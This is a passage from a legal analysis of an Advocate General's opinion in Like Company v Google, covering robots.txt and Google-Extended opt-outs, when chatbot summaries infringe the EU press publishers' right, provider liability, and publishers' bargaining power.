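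The ruling makes sense if a publisher can refuse some companies and accept others, which it must be able to do to sell licences. But it makes refusing all of them hard, because the publisher has to know the name of every bot, and one company may use several. OpenAI and Anthropic each have separate names for collecting training data, building a search index and fetching a page at a user's request, and specification.website's *robots.txt for AI crawlers* warns that blocking GPTBot leaves the other two OpenAI bots unaffected. An asterisk would block every bot, including Google's search crawler unless the publisher made an exception for it.

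Many publishers have not even blocked individual bots by name. The IPTC, a standards body for the news industry, automatically checks news sites' files, and its *AI preferences and opt-out signals* found that 41.3% of the sites it crawled blocked CCBot, the highest share among the bots for which it gives figures. The IPTC recommends thirteen ways to express an opt-out, including plain-language statements, metadata on individual pages and firewall blocking.

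Using more than one technique has a practical advantage, because robots.txt applies to a website, not to an article. If another site republishes the article, a crawler there will find only that site's instructions. Metadata embedded in a file can stay with a copy of the file, but it is lost if someone pastes the text into a new page.

### Is ignoring robots.txt circumvention?

For training, Szpunar treats robots.txt as a way to opt out. A developer that ignores a valid instruction therefore cannot rely on the TDM exception, even if it has not circumvented anything.

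The Advocate General's position on retrieval is less clear. Neither the press release of the Court of Justice of the European Union nor KIberblick reports that he classifies robots.txt as an effective technical measure. At point 227, in a passage that Schrepel quotes, he mentions robots.txt together with "other measures designed to block those bots". This is weak evidence of his view on circumvention because the passage is about implied consent, though the wording might suggest that he regards the file as a kind of block.

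Ignoring a robots.txt file is probably not circumvention on its own. The file works only if a crawler reads and obeys it, and the server will still deliver the page to one that does not. Under the IETF's specification, the rules "are not a form of access authorization". MDN's *robots.txt configuration*, a guide for web developers, likewise describes the file as optional and warns that some bots ignore it. EU law requires an effective measure to control access, and it is hard to argue that such a file does.

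A federal judge in New York reached the same conclusion under a similar American statute in December 2025, when he dismissed the publisher Ziff Davis's claim that OpenAI had circumvented the publisher's robots.txt files. He compared such a file to a sign asking people to keep off the grass, which does not control access to the lawn.

In the EU, a chatbot provider that ignores robots.txt may have breached an opt-out. That would matter if the provider needed the text and data mining exception for one of its technical copies. If it could rely instead on the exception for temporary copies, and its answer gave only facts, the publisher would probably have no claim.

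A publisher is in a stronger position if its server enforces the instruction by checking which bot is requesting a page and refusing to send the page to bots it has barred. If a barred bot then requests the page under a false name, its operator has evaded a working restriction, which is much closer to circumventing a paywall than to ignoring an instruction. Blocking works well against companies that run a separate bot for their chatbot, but Google does not run one.

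### Does leaving a page open imply consent?

Google argued that publishers implicitly consent to a chatbot's use of their articles if they leave them freely accessible. It had won with a similar argument in Germany's Federal Court of Justice in 2010. An artist had put pictures of her work on her website without blocking search engines, and Google's image search displayed small versions of them. The court held that Google could take her decision to post the pictures without blocking search engines as consent to the usual kind of image search, because she could have prevented it with simple technical means.

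At point 227, Szpunar rejects the argument as applied to chatbots. He says that bots which collect pages for chatbots do not differ fundamentally from those which index pages for search, and that Google uses the same bots for both. Schrepel quotes him as saying that blocking them "may affect the display of the website concerned in search engines". A publisher may therefore leave its pages open because it needs readers from search, so their being open is a poor reason to infer that it also agrees to a chatbot's use of them.

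Image search is also a weak comparison because it showed a small picture to help people find the artist's page, whereas a chatbot's summary may satisfy them without a visit. Consent to appearing in image search is therefore little evidence of consent to being summarised by a chatbot.

The Court of Justice set strict conditions for implied consent in *Soulier and Doke* (2016), a case about a French scheme for digitising out-of-print books. Authors could object within six months of their book's entry in a database, but the scheme did not ensure that each author actually knew about it. The Court held that an author's silence could not count as consent unless the author had been told about the future use and how to prevent it. A publisher that put an article online before news chatbots existed could hardly have been told that they would use it or how to stop them.

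Rejecting implied consent removes one of Google's defences, but Like Company would still have to prove infringement. The rejection matters even less for training, because Article 4 does not depend on consent.

### What Google-Extended controls

A publisher can put the name Google-Extended in robots.txt to refuse Gemini and stay in Google Search, which might seem to solve the problem that Szpunar describes at point 227. However, no bot has that name. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining Google-Extended*, which draws on Google's documentation as of September 2026, explains that Google's ordinary crawlers still fetch the page. The entry sets out what the company's other systems may do with the copy.

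The setting covers training future Gemini models that power the Gemini apps and the version that Google sells to developers through its cloud service. It also covers grounding with content from the Search index. A publisher can apply the setting to the whole site or to some pages, for example to offer Gemini its archive but withhold current news. Google may take up to a day to notice a change.

According to the documentation, the setting does not affect whether a site appears in Google Search or how high it ranks. It also does not keep articles out of AI Overviews or AI Mode, the features that generate answers within Search. Google Search could therefore show an AI summary of an article whose publisher had refused to let Gemini use it.

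To keep their text out of the AI features in Google Search, publishers at first had to use instructions that limit the text shown in search results, or remove the page from Search altogether. In June 2026, Google added an opt-out from these features, according to *Brussels is asking publishers whether Google's AI opt-out is any use* (Stanciuc, 2026). The opt-out is meant to leave ordinary rankings unaffected. Publishers set it in Search Console, Google's tool for site owners, not in robots.txt. In July, the European Commission sent publishers a questionnaire asking whether they planned to use the opt-out and what would persuade them to.

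Google-Extended weakens the factual basis of point 227 for Gemini today, because it lets a publisher refuse grounding without blocking Google's search crawler, at least if Google follows its own documentation. Szpunar evidently knew of the setting, since KIberblick reports that he accepts it as an opt-out from training.

It helps Google much less in Like Company's case. Google announced the setting on 28 September 2023, more than two months after the dolphin article appeared. At first, Google described it as a choice about whether a site would help improve Bard and the developer version. According to Rijo, Google added grounding to the description only on 25 April 2025, almost eleven months after the alleged infringement ended on 31 May 2024. Until then, a publisher could not have learned from the description that the setting also covered live retrieval.

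Even now, a publisher's failure to use Google-Extended should not be treated as consent. Otherwise, any AI company could create its own setting and treat every site that had not found it as willing. Article 4 does require rightholders to object, but the legislature adopted that rule for mining, with other conditions attached, and not for the press publishers' right in general.

The setting also has a legal weakness for publishers, because it takes effect when Google's crawler already has the page and so does not restrict access. If Gemini used the page anyway, Google would have ignored an express refusal, but it is hard to see which technical measure it would have circumvented. To get the stronger protection Szpunar gives to technical barriers, a publisher would have to block Google's shared crawler, and could then disappear from Search.

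Rijo cites a December 2025 survey by the software company BuzzStream, in which only 46% of 100 leading British and American news sites blocked Google-Extended, compared with 62% for GPTBot. BuzzStream later found that AI products cited 92.3% of the top news sites that blocked Google-Extended. That figure also covers ChatGPT and the AI features in Search, which Google-Extended does not control, so it does not show that Google ignored the refusals.

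### The search for a common standard

A publisher currently has to deal with each company's bots and settings separately. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI reduces the uncertainty about how to refuse training. Its copyright chapter commits signatories to using crawlers that follow robots.txt. They also commit to respecting other machine-readable protocols if a standards organisation has adopted them, or if they are technically workable, widely used by rightholders and generally agreed at EU level.

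The code also addresses shared crawlers. It encourages signatories that run a search engine to ensure that opting out of training does not directly harm a site's indexing. This is weaker than a commitment, and the code itself is voluntary.

In late October 2026, Google, Microsoft, Anthropic and OpenAI promised that by 2027 they would support a common signal against training. Cooper (2026) explains in *What the New AI Training Opt-Out Really Means* that a site would add a few lines to robots.txt to refuse training by all crawlers. This would spare publishers the growing list of crawler names that caused trouble in *HowardsHome*.

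The proposal has no official status at the IETF, where anyone may submit a draft. An IETF working group on AI preferences has spent almost two years on two other drafts, one defining the uses a site can refuse and one explaining how to express the refusal in robots.txt. Cooper thinks the companies' support could make the new signal a standard in practice, whatever the group decides. According to specification.website, Google applies the common opt-out only where a site's robots.txt does not specify Google-Extended. A publisher that has expressly allowed Google-Extended would therefore have to change that entry too.

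The common signal does not cover grounding, which is a serious gap for news publishers. According to Cooper, the IETF group has made progress on defining training and has mostly agreed on a provisional definition of search. Its members still disagree about the other uses of a page after training.

Cloudflare has proposed an alternative called Content-Signal, which lets a site set separate permissions for search, AI answers and training. The Norwegian newspaper *Dagbladet* allows search and refuses the other two. This is close to what many publishers want, but IPTC's *robots.txt — Content-Signal* found it on only 21 of 502 publishers' sites. With so few users, the signal would be hard to class as widely adopted under the code of practice. But Article 4(3) does not require wide adoption, so a court could still treat the signal as a valid reservation.

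The European Commission could settle some of these questions without new legislation. In December 2025, it began consulting on which opt-out protocols AI companies should recognise, aiming to publish a list of generally agreed ones. In 2026, it also held a broader consultation on copyright. *Key Issues* (2026), by Creative Commons, the non-profit behind the open licences, criticises the continuing lack of an agreed standard and says that existing tools such as robots.txt are not respected. It proposes a standard and an EU registry of opt-outs.

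A registry could help a photographer or freelance journalist who does not control the robots.txt file of the site that publishes their work. It would suit news publishers less well if they had to register every article, since a large newspaper may publish hundreds a day. Registering whole websites would be easier, but would again not protect an article that someone had copied to another site.

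## When does the chatbot's answer itself infringe, and who is responsible?

A publisher that leaves its pages open to everyone, including bots, can still have a claim over what a chatbot shows its users. Szpunar proposes that an answer should fall within the publisher's reproduction right if it recognisably reuses the article's form of expression, to the extent that the user no longer needs the original. This is the relevant claim for Like Company because its portals have no paywall.

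### Facts, expression and replacement

Recital 57 of the CDSM Directive states that the publishers' right does not extend to "mere facts". Szpunar explains this by the purpose of the right, which according to the Court of Justice of the European Union is to protect the investment in a publication, not to create a monopoly on the news. If the right covered facts, the first newspaper to report a minister's resignation could stop rival websites from mentioning it for two years.

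The right protects the particular way an article presents the news, including its wording. It presumably also protects some things that survive a change of wording, such as the order in which a reporter reveals the details or the choice of opening scene, because Rijo reports that Szpunar does not consider paraphrase safe in itself. A language model can replace half the words in an article with synonyms at almost no cost, so a rule against only word-for-word copying would be easy to evade.

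To infringe, an answer must contain recognisable expression from the article and must also replace the article. If a chatbot quotes one striking sentence and links to the page, the sentence is recognisable, but the user still has a reason to read the rest. A thorough factual summary may leave the user with no reason to open the page, yet it takes none of the article's expression. Schrepel notes Szpunar's observation, at point 130, that copyright does not protect against competition as such. An answer therefore does not infringe merely because the publisher loses a reader.

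Replacement is the harder element to apply, because it seems to depend on what the user wanted. The wording of the press release points to a better reading, in which an answer replaces an article when it reuses so much of the article's expression that the user can do without the original. Whether a bare fact satisfies the user is irrelevant on this reading. Otherwise, almost any good answer would replace the article, since someone who asks for a football score needs nothing more once they have it.

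### Earlier cases on recognisability

The press release does not cite a case for the recognisability test. The closest precedent on a related right is *Pelham* (C-476/17, 2019), in which members of the electronic group Kraftwerk objected to a hip-hop song that repeated a two-second rhythm from one of their recordings. They relied on the record producers' right, which, much like the press publishers' right, protects an investment and does not require originality. The Court of Justice held that even a very short sample reproduces part of a recording, unless the musician has changed it enough to make it unrecognisable to the ear.

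Szpunar was also the Advocate General in *Pelham*, where he proposed requiring permission for any sample. The judges adopted a less strict rule that allowed unrecognisable samples without permission.

*Pelham* supports only part of Szpunar's present test. The song's producers had taken the actual sounds from Kraftwerk's recording. Hiring a drummer to play the same rhythm would not have infringed the record producers' right, which protects only the recording. A paraphrase is more like the drummer's performance, so *Pelham* is weak support for a claim that a paraphrase infringes. Szpunar's test is also more lenient than *Pelham*, under which two seconds of rhythm can infringe without replacing the song.

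*Mio* (2025), a copyright case about furniture, is a better precedent for reuse without exact copying. The Court held that infringement depends on whether the creative elements of the protected design are recognisable in the other product. That test relies on creative elements because copyright protects creative choices, but Like Company claims no copyright. For a routine news report with little creativity, a court would need another way to decide which features make up its form of expression.

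Replacement also matters in database law. In *Innoweb v Wegener* (2013), a Dutch website let users search the car advertisements on several other sites at once. The Court found that this could infringe the database right, partly because users no longer needed to visit the original sites, whose owners could lose advertising revenue. Like Company fears the same loss, but Szpunar's test is narrower than a rule based on lost visits, because the answer must also reuse the article's expression.

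### How the test fits with very short extracts

Article 15 does not cover "individual words or very short extracts", because the legislature thought using them would not undermine publishers' investment. Recital 58 adds that courts should not interpret the exclusion so broadly that the right becomes ineffective.

Under Italy's copyright act, an extract counts as "very short" if the reader still needs to consult the whole article. This closely resembles Szpunar's replacement test. He knew the Italian rules well from the earlier case that Meta brought over them, but the press release does not connect his test to the Italian definition.

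If the Court adopted the Italian approach, any extract that replaced the article would be too long for the exclusion, so the two rules would fit together. They would fit less well under a fixed word limit, because twelve words can contain everything of interest in a forty-word news brief, and a chatbot could copy those words freely if the limit were generous.

Long articles raise the opposite difficulty, because under a strict replacement test their publishers would have to tolerate more copying. If a chatbot closely retells one chapter of a long investigation, the user still has good reason to read the others. Yet the publishers' right covers parts of publications as well as whole ones, as Verfassungsblog points out. Like Company objects to this result when it opposes measuring extracts as a proportion of the article. A court could avoid it by considering whether the answer replaces the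 part it reuses.

### Two answers about a kiosk

Suppose that a free local news site publishes this short report about a stall selling lángos, a Hungarian fried dough:

> For forty-one summers, Erzsi Varga has lit the fryer on the pier before the first swimmers are awake. This summer is her last. In September her rent doubles to 600,000 forints a month, and she has worked out on a paper plate that she would need to sell another hundred lángos a day to cover it. "I have two hands," she says, "and one of them is holding the tongs."

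A user asks a chatbot what is happening to the kiosk and receives this answer:

> The lángos kiosk on the pier will close after this summer because its rent is doubling to 600,000 forints a month in September. Its owner, Erzsi Varga, has run it for 41 years.

This answer probably does not infringe under Szpunar's test, even though it contains nearly all the news in the report and many users will not open the page after reading it. It presents the facts in a plain order and leaves out the scene on the pier, the paper plate and the joke.

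Another user asks for the story and gets a longer answer:

> Erzsi Varga has spent forty-one summers heating her fryer before the earliest swimmers wake up, but this one will be her last. Her rent is doubling in September, to 600,000 forints a month. Varga worked out on a paper plate that she would have to sell a hundred more lángos every day. She points out that she only has two hands, and the tongs are already in one of them.

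The longer answer probably infringes, although it never repeats more than five words of the report in a row. It follows the report sentence by sentence, gives the same details in the same order, and leaves the user no reason to read the report itself.

The joke is Varga's, and any newspaper may report that she made it. It counts against the chatbot here only because the answer also takes everything around it. The result could also change if these four sentences were the opening of a 2,000-word article on the harbour company's contracts, since most of that article would remain unread.

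### The dolphin summary

Rijo reports that, in Szpunar's view, the dolphin summary does not appear to meet the test. The Hungarian court will have to compare the Hungarian texts itself.

The article did not mention the pool or its dimensions, so those details cannot come from the article's form of expression. Gemini could have taken mainly the singer's name, the lake and his plan for the dolphins, all of which are facts. According to Wolters Kluwer, the article also referred readers to the publisher's earlier reports on other parts of the singer's life, including a stay in hospital. A close retelling would probably have included some of that, but the known details of Gemini's answer include none of it.

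This is broadly the defence Google put forward from the start. *Text generation*, from the German technology news site heise, reports Google's position that Gemini merely referred to some of the article's facts. *CJEU to rule on AI and copyright in a landmark case*, by the law firm Stephenson Harwood, adds that Google attributed any resemblance to coincidence or hallucination.

Hallucination is an awkward defence for a service that people use to learn the news, but it defeats a claim under Article 15. The publisher may still lose a visit from a user who believes the invented summary, and may also be blamed for its false details. Article 15 does not address that harm, so the publisher would have to rely on other law, such as national rules on unfair competition.

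The Hungarian court also asked whether it matters that a chatbot merely predicts the next word. Eunseo Hong of Courthouse News reported that Google's lawyer said at the hearing that the model builds text probabilistically from learned patterns and does not retrieve stored passages. That describes a model working from its training alone. But when the system has placed an article in the context window, the most probable next words may well be the article's own. The test in the press release compares the answer with the article, regardless of how the software chose the words.

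### When does a chatbot make an article available?

Szpunar first considers whether an answer copies the article and then, separately, whether the chatbot makes the article available to the public. The European Copyright Society had suggested that the Court consider the questions on these two rights together.

The Advocate General sets a higher threshold for the right of making available than for the reproduction right. As a rule, a chatbot infringes the right of making available when its answers to users' questions about an article systematically reproduce the article's form of expression, recognisable to the same extent as for copying. A single close retelling could therefore infringe only the reproduction right.

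This follows naturally from what the Court means by a public, which is an indeterminate and fairly large number of people. A chatbot usually shows each answer to one person, but the Court also counts people who have access one after another, as it did in *Tom Kabinet* (2019), a case about a website that sold second-hand e-books. If everyone who asks about an article receives a close retelling, the chatbot makes the article accessible to a public, but this is hard to say if only one user in a thousand receives one. The press release does not give this explanation, but the opinion has a heading on whether the chatbot gives access to "a public".

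To prove systematic reuse, a publisher would have to ask the chatbot about the same article many times, preferably in different words and from different accounts, because a language model's answers to the same question can vary. The press release does not say how many of the answers must be recognisable. Like Company has put forward only one answer, which would hardly be enough even if it had been a close retelling.

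The opinion then considers whether the chatbot uses "specific technical means" or addresses "a new public". Under the Court's case law, a second communication of material that is already public needs permission if it uses a different technical means from the first or reaches a new public. In *ITV Broadcasting v TVCatchup* (2013), for example, a company streamed television broadcasts over the internet, and the Court did not require a new public because streaming was a different means from broadcasting.

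Google's argument that there is no new public succeeds for ordinary links, but the same argument failed in *Renckhoff* (2018). A German pupil had downloaded a photograph from a travel website, where anyone could see it, and her school put it on its own website as part of her presentation. The Court held that the school had communicated the photograph to a new public. Otherwise, the school could have kept showing the photograph even after the photographer had it removed from the travel site, whereas a link to it would have stopped working.

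Live retrieval falls between the two. If a publisher deletes an article, a chatbot that fetches the page each time will fail to find it, just as a link to it would stop working. But the user reads the text in the chatbot's window, from the provider's servers, and never visits the publisher's page. The comparison with *Renckhoff* seems stronger, particularly where the provider keeps the text in a cache. In the Belgian case, Szpunar's view, as the CJEU summarises it, was that reusing an article already online is an autonomous act, which also counts against Google's argument.

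The Advocate General concludes that systematic reuse will generally infringe, so he must have found that at least one of the two conditions can be met, but the press release does not identify which. Before the opinion, *Generative AI and the scope of EU copyright law* also argued that AI-generated answers may amount to communication to the public, especially when the system is open to everyone.

### Who makes the copy?

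The Hungarian court's fourth question assumed that a user had asked for the text, so Google could argue that the user was responsible for the result. Since private users are exempt, the publisher would then often have no claim against anyone.

EU case law gives that argument limited support. In *VCAST* (2017), customers chose television programmes and a company recorded them in the customers' cloud storage. The Court refused to treat the recordings simply as the customers' private copies, because the company also gave them access to the programmes. A chatbot provider similarly does two things when its system finds an article and then rewrites it. The Munich court in *GEMA v OpenAI* likewise held the company, not its users, responsible for song lyrics that its chatbot produced in response to simple prompts.

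Szpunar holds the provider responsible for an infringing use in two situations. The first is where such use is inherent in the provider's business model, as it clearly would be for a service that advertised full retellings of subscriber articles.

Gemini is harder to classify. A general chatbot should fall into this category only if its design or marketing steers it towards close retellings of articles. Publishers could argue that answering questions about the news from other people's articles is itself a business model built on their work, but the infringing use must be inherent, and many answers about the news contain only facts. Including every chatbot that retrieves news would also make a provider's precautions irrelevant to its liability for news answers.

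A provider is also responsible if it has not taken appropriate measures to counter infringing uses credibly and effectively. KIberblick describes the standard as the precautions one can expect of a diligent operator.

This wording closely resembles the Grand Chamber's judgment in *YouTube and Cyando* (C-682/18, 2021), although the press release does not mention that case. Users had uploaded music, films and books without permission to YouTube and to Uploaded, a file-hosting service run by Cyando. The Court held that a platform does not itself communicate such uploads to the public merely by hosting them, but does if it contributes more actively, for instance by failing to remove a file promptly after learning that it is illegal. A platform is also liable if it knows, or should know, that its users generally share protected material illegally and it lacks the technical measures expected of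 a reasonably diligent operator.

The comparison with YouTube is generous to chatbot providers. YouTube stored videos that other people had chosen and uploaded, whereas Google's system selects the article and generates the answer. One could fairly argue that a company is responsible for its software's output whatever precautions it took, as a newspaper is responsible for a plagiarised article even if its editor checked the text. In Szpunar's favour, the user's request influences the answer, and no provider can predict every sentence a model will produce. The comparison fits best when a user pastes in an article and asks for a light rewrite.

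Under this standard, a provider with good safeguards is not responsible if a close retelling gets through anyway. A user who asked for it out of personal interest is exempt, so the publisher bears the loss.

### Google's measures

According to Schrepel, Szpunar remarks at point 238 that Google seems to have put appropriate measures in place. This helps Google, because a publisher whose text is recognisable in the chatbot's answer might still lose on the question of whether Google is responsible. But the remark is tentative, and the Hungarian court will decide the facts.

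It will also have to consider Google's conduct in the period Like Company complains about, June 2023 to May 2024, when Bard and Gemini were new. Safeguards Google added later would be relevant to an order about its future conduct, but cannot show that it took adequate care at the time.

KIberblick notes that the opinion does not specify which measures are appropriate, and suggests instructing the model not to quote, limiting the length of borrowed passages and comparing the answer with the original. Google's developer documentation already lists "recitation" as a reason Gemini may stop generating an answer.

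A filter that looks for long runs of identical words would catch a copied paragraph but miss the second kiosk answer. Since a paraphrase can also infringe, a provider that relied on such a filter alone might struggle to call its measures effective. It would also have to compare the structure and details of the answer with those of the source. Language models can do this reasonably well, but it takes some time and money for every answer.

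In one respect, a chatbot provider can detect protected material more easily than YouTube can. YouTube has to recognise a protected song among millions of uploads, usually by comparing them with reference files that rightholders have supplied. A retrieval system already has both the article and the draft answer to compare, so it is reasonable to expect more of the provider.

### Too vague, too narrow or too broad?

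Bonadio and colleagues, whose study Google funded, would give publishers less protection than Szpunar does. They argue that Article 15 does not cover paraphrased summaries that stay within the limit for very short extracts.

They and Szpunar reach the same result for a two-line factual answer. They could differ over a short answer that keeps an article's distinctive phrasing, particularly if the article was itself short. The exclusion does not cover a long retelling, which is neither very short nor an extract in the ordinary sense, so the provider has to show that it took only facts.

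The best argument for their position is that publishers get this protection without having to show originality, so it should arguably cover only the published text and leave close imitation to the journalists' copyright. Otherwise, a publisher could have a claim over the structure of an article too banal for copyright to protect. But recital 58 requires an effective right, and a right limited to exact wording would be nearly useless against software that can rephrase any article in seconds. Szpunar's requirement that the answer also replace the article reduces the risk of overprotection, and on balance his position seems better.

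Publishers are more likely to find the test too narrow. Most people who ask a chatbot about the news want to know what happened, and a factual answer gives them that for free. Szpunar seems less convinced that this harms the press in general. According to Schrepel, he says at point 233 that chatbot answers may complement the press rather than substitute for it.

Whether readers click through is an empirical question, but the answer would not change the legal status of facts. The legislature would have to create a different right, perhaps a right to payment, to protect publishers against purely factual summaries. The courts could not easily derive such a right from a directive whose preamble excludes facts. The European Copyright Society also warned that a rash decision could push Europe towards a licensing economy in which foreign multinationals supply AI as a service, without ensuring that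 creators consent or receive a fair share.

The complaint that the test is vague is harder to answer. The reported wording does not specify how recognisable the original article must be, or to whom. A journalist may recognise her own article in a summary that an ordinary reader would find generic. Courts handle similar uncertainty in copyright cases about novels and songs, but they compare one pair of works at a time, after hearing both sides. A chatbot provider has to apply the test automatically to millions of answers in many languages.

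It can deal with much of the uncertainty by keeping answers short and factual and drawing on several sources, which makes an answer less likely to reproduce any one article's structure. This works poorly when the user asks for a summary of a single named article, as the user in the dolphin case did.

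## Do these rules give publishers real bargaining power?

Under Szpunar's proposal, a chatbot provider could report the facts in an open article without paying. A publisher that wants to be paid would have to sell something else, such as access to restricted pages or permission to retell its articles closely. Szpunar believes publishers are well placed to do so, but Schrepel objects that Szpunar assumed their bargaining strength without checking it.

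### Szpunar's fair balance

When EU courts interpret copyright rules, they have to strike a fair balance between fundamental rights. The EU's Charter protects intellectual property, but also the freedom to receive information and to conduct a business.

At the start of his opinion, Szpunar sets out the press publishers' complaints that chatbot companies take articles from their websites without permission or payment, and that the resulting summaries may replace the articles and threaten the publishers' survival. Near the end, he argues that his interpretation balances the publishers' interests fairly against the others.

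According to Schrepel, Szpunar first says, at point 233, that chatbot answers may work in synergy with the press, then that chatbots which get around access restrictions threaten publishers and add little value. He concludes at point 235 that his interpretation "leaves those publishers in a strong bargaining position vis-à-vis chatbot providers". Chatbots need press articles to answer questions about the news accurately, and publishers can block scraping and sue over recognisable answers. A provider that wants the articles should therefore be willing to pay for them.

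This argument has some merit. If the Court agreed with Szpunar, a provider that circumvented an effective block would risk an injunction and damages, so blocks would be worth more to publishers than they are now. But the argument shows only that chatbots need the press as a whole, not that they need any particular newspaper.

### Schrepel's audit

Schrepel published an audit of the opinion on 16 November 2026. He went through all its points (239 by his count, 240 by Rijo's) and recorded each one where Szpunar states, in his own voice, a premise about the market, such as about prices, licensing, traffic or whether technical measures are adequate. A second coder read all the points with a broader instruction and without seeing the first list. The final list reconciles the two readings.

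The list contains 34 points, about one in seven, and 18 of them cite no source. The other 16 cite a mix of legal scholarship, court documents, studies by the European Parliament and the EU's intellectual property office, press reports, and blog posts by Cloudflare and Google. Only one gives a statistic, on searches that end without a click. It comes from a marketing website, and Szpunar notes in the same footnote that Google disputes it.

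None of the 34 cites a competition authority, although the European Commission and the national authorities of France, Germany, Spain and the United Kingdom have all examined the dealings between publishers and Google since 2020. Schrepel also searched 1,487 EU competition judgments for case law that Szpunar could have used.

The count alone does not discredit the opinion. Schrepel accepts that a premise can be true without a source and that several of these premises are standard. An Advocate General interprets legislation and does not conduct market inquiries. The count also gives a passing remark the same weight as point 235, on which the claim of a fair balance largely depends.

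Szpunar's premise at point 137, that individual licensing would involve considerable transaction costs, is in tension with point 235. He was probably discussing training, since point 135 concerns the effect of free training on licensing revenue, but the same difficulty arises with live retrieval. If a contract costs more to negotiate than a small portal's articles are worth, the portal gains little from a strong right.

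Even if Szpunar is wrong about bargaining power, his reading of Article 15 could still be correct, because facts remain free to use however weak publishers are in negotiations. Schrepel's criticism therefore supports additional rules on negotiation better than it supports a broader right.

Jörg Hoffmann had already argued in 2025, in *Technological Determination of AI-Relevant Press and Copyright Law*, that answers to the Hungarian court's questions could not resolve every problem between AI and copyright. He wanted wider concerns such as media plurality to be re-evaluated from an antitrust perspective.

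### What happens if there is no deal?

Economists judge bargaining power partly by each side's outside option, which is what it can do if negotiations fail. A seller with other buyers can refuse a low offer, but one who would lose far more by refusing than by accepting, as the buyer usually knows, has to take almost any price.

The table compares two imaginary publishers that would each earn €100,000 a year if there were no chatbots. The first is a local site funded by advertising, which gets 60% of its revenue from visitors who arrive through Google Search. The second is a newspaper that gets only 15% of its revenue through search, because its subscribers mostly come to it directly. Chatbot answers based on their articles would cost the local site €8,000 and the newspaper €20,000, because the newspaper has more exclusive reporting to lose.

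| Publisher's choice | Local site's revenue | Newspaper's revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Let the chatbot use the articles for free | €92,000 | €80,000 |
| Block a bot shared with search, and disappear from search | €40,000 at most | €65,000 to €85,000 |
| Block a separate chatbot bot | €92,000 to €100,000 | €80,000 to €100,000 |

The local site would lose at least €52,000 by blocking a shared bot, so it can't credibly threaten to do so. The newspaper could gain up to €5,000 by blocking the bot, and in that case it would reject any licence that paid less. Szpunar's argument holds for the newspaper if the block protects its revenue.

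That condition explains the ranges in the table. If the chatbot can find the same facts on another site, readers will still get their answer and the publisher will recover nothing by refusing. Schrepel likewise argues that a provider that loses one publisher can base its answers on another. An exclusive investigation is much harder to replace than a report on a council meeting that three other sites also covered.

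Schrepel's other main objection is that Google uses the same bots for search and its chatbot, as Szpunar notes at point 227. It applies much more to Google than to companies with separate bots. The Google-Extended setting has also weakened the objection for Gemini, though it places no technical restriction on access.

An earlier dispute in Germany shows how much traffic a publisher can lose when it refuses to let Google use its material. Germany introduced its own press publishers' right in 2013. The following year, Axel Springer, the publisher of *Bild* and *Die Welt*, stopped Google from showing text extracts and small pictures from four of its sites. Their pages still appeared in Search, but after two weeks the company said that visits from Google's search results had fallen by almost 40% and those from Google News by almost 80%. It then let Google use the material for free. Axel Springer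 had an interest in showing its dependence on Google, but it also gave up a right it had lobbied for.

Google has tested how it would fare without results from EU press publishers. For about two and a half months from November 2024, it hid these results from 1% of its users in eight EU countries. Google reported that these people used its services 0.8% less and that its advertising revenue did not measurably change.

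The experiment is weaker evidence about chatbots than about search. Users could still find news from outside the EU, and a search engine with fewer news results is still mostly useful, whereas a chatbot that can't find out who won yesterday's election gives a bad answer. Google also designed the test and published the results during its dispute with publishers over payment. Still, if Google loses so little by removing every EU publisher, it's hard to see why it would worry about losing a single regional portal.

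Some publishers do have enough power to get paid. In 2025, Amazon agreed to license material from *The New York Times*, reportedly for $20 million to $25 million a year. The newspaper has a large archive, a worldwide reputation and millions of subscribers. *AI, press and licensing* (2024), a report by the British research firm Enders Analysis, describes such agreements as deals for the chosen few and rates publishers' bargaining position as strongest for up-to-date material. The second point supports Szpunar, because retrieval depends on current news.

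Smaller publishers seem to have gained much less. In an interview with The Capitol Forum, Courtney Radsch, who studies the media market, described a "long tail" of local, regional and non-English-language outlets that receive no payment and remain outside the licensing market. Like Company, a Hungarian-language publisher of regional portals, fits her description closely. Some start-ups are trying to act as intermediaries for such outlets, which could reduce transaction costs.

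### How many readers do AI answers cost?

Szpunar suggests that chatbots may complement the press. This can be compared with data on what people click, but most of that evidence concerns AI Overviews in Google Search, not the Gemini chatbot.

The Pew Research Center analysed browsing records voluntarily shared by 900 US adults. They made 68,879 Google searches in March 2025, and about 18% of these produced an AI summary. Users clicked on an ordinary search result in 8% of visits to results pages with a summary, compared with 15% of visits to pages without one. They clicked on a link inside the summary in only 1% of visits to pages that had one. They ended their browsing session after 26% of visits to pages with a summary, compared with 16% for pages without one.

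Pew observed real searches, so its figures are more useful than a survey of what people remember doing. But it did not randomly assign who saw a summary. Google shows summaries more often for longer searches and questions, and some people making those searches might not have clicked anyway. Only about 5% of the links in the summaries led to news sites, so the effect on newspapers could be larger or smaller than the average.

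Google called the study's methodology flawed and its set of searches unrepresentative. In August 2025, Elizabeth Reid, the head of Google Search, wrote that total clicks from unpaid search results to websites had been relatively stable over the previous year. She added that visitors were slightly less likely to return immediately to the results page. Google did not publish the data behind these claims. Even if the claims are accurate, newspapers could have lost clicks while other sites gained them.

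In January 2026, the Reuters Institute at Oxford published figures for about 2,500 news sites from Chartbeat, a company that measures traffic for publishers. Visits from Google Search fell by 33% worldwide between November 2024 and November 2025, and by 38% in the United States. Some of the American decline probably reflects the presidential election in November 2024, which made the starting month unusually busy. Google also changes its ranking system regularly, so AI summaries may not explain the whole decline.

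There is less evidence on chatbots themselves. TollBit, which sells publishers tools for charging AI bots, reported in early 2025 that AI search products sent sites about 96% fewer visitors, relative to use, than ordinary Google searches did. TollBit profits if publishers are worried, but its result is plausible because a chatbot is meant to give a complete answer, while an ordinary search engine lists sites to visit.

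ICLE, an American research centre that is often sceptical of competition intervention, accepts that AI summaries appear to reduce click-through rates. It considers the early evidence for this better than the evidence behind publishers' older complaints about links and short extracts. Taken together, the data are fairly good evidence that AI summaries in search substitute for visits to publishers' sites, and they make point 233 look optimistic. They do not establish how many readers a particular newspaper loses to a chatbot's factual answers.

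### How Google and publishers reacted

Google's public response to the opinion focused on training. Its spokesperson welcomed Szpunar's view of the mining exception and said that Gemini learns linguistic patterns to create original outputs and does not replicate content (Kitson, 2026, *Setback for Google as EU court adviser warns AI chatbot may breach*). The company also pointed to its controls for publishers. The point about patterns, like Google's argument at the hearing, fits training better than retrieval.

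Angela Mills Wade, executive director of the European Publishers Council, said publishers should not have to choose between being visible in search and protecting their rights. She also said Google should not be able to use its control over access to readers to obtain articles for its AI services. Her objection is close to Schrepel's. She accepts that publishers have rights, but doubts they can risk using them against a company that brings them their readers.

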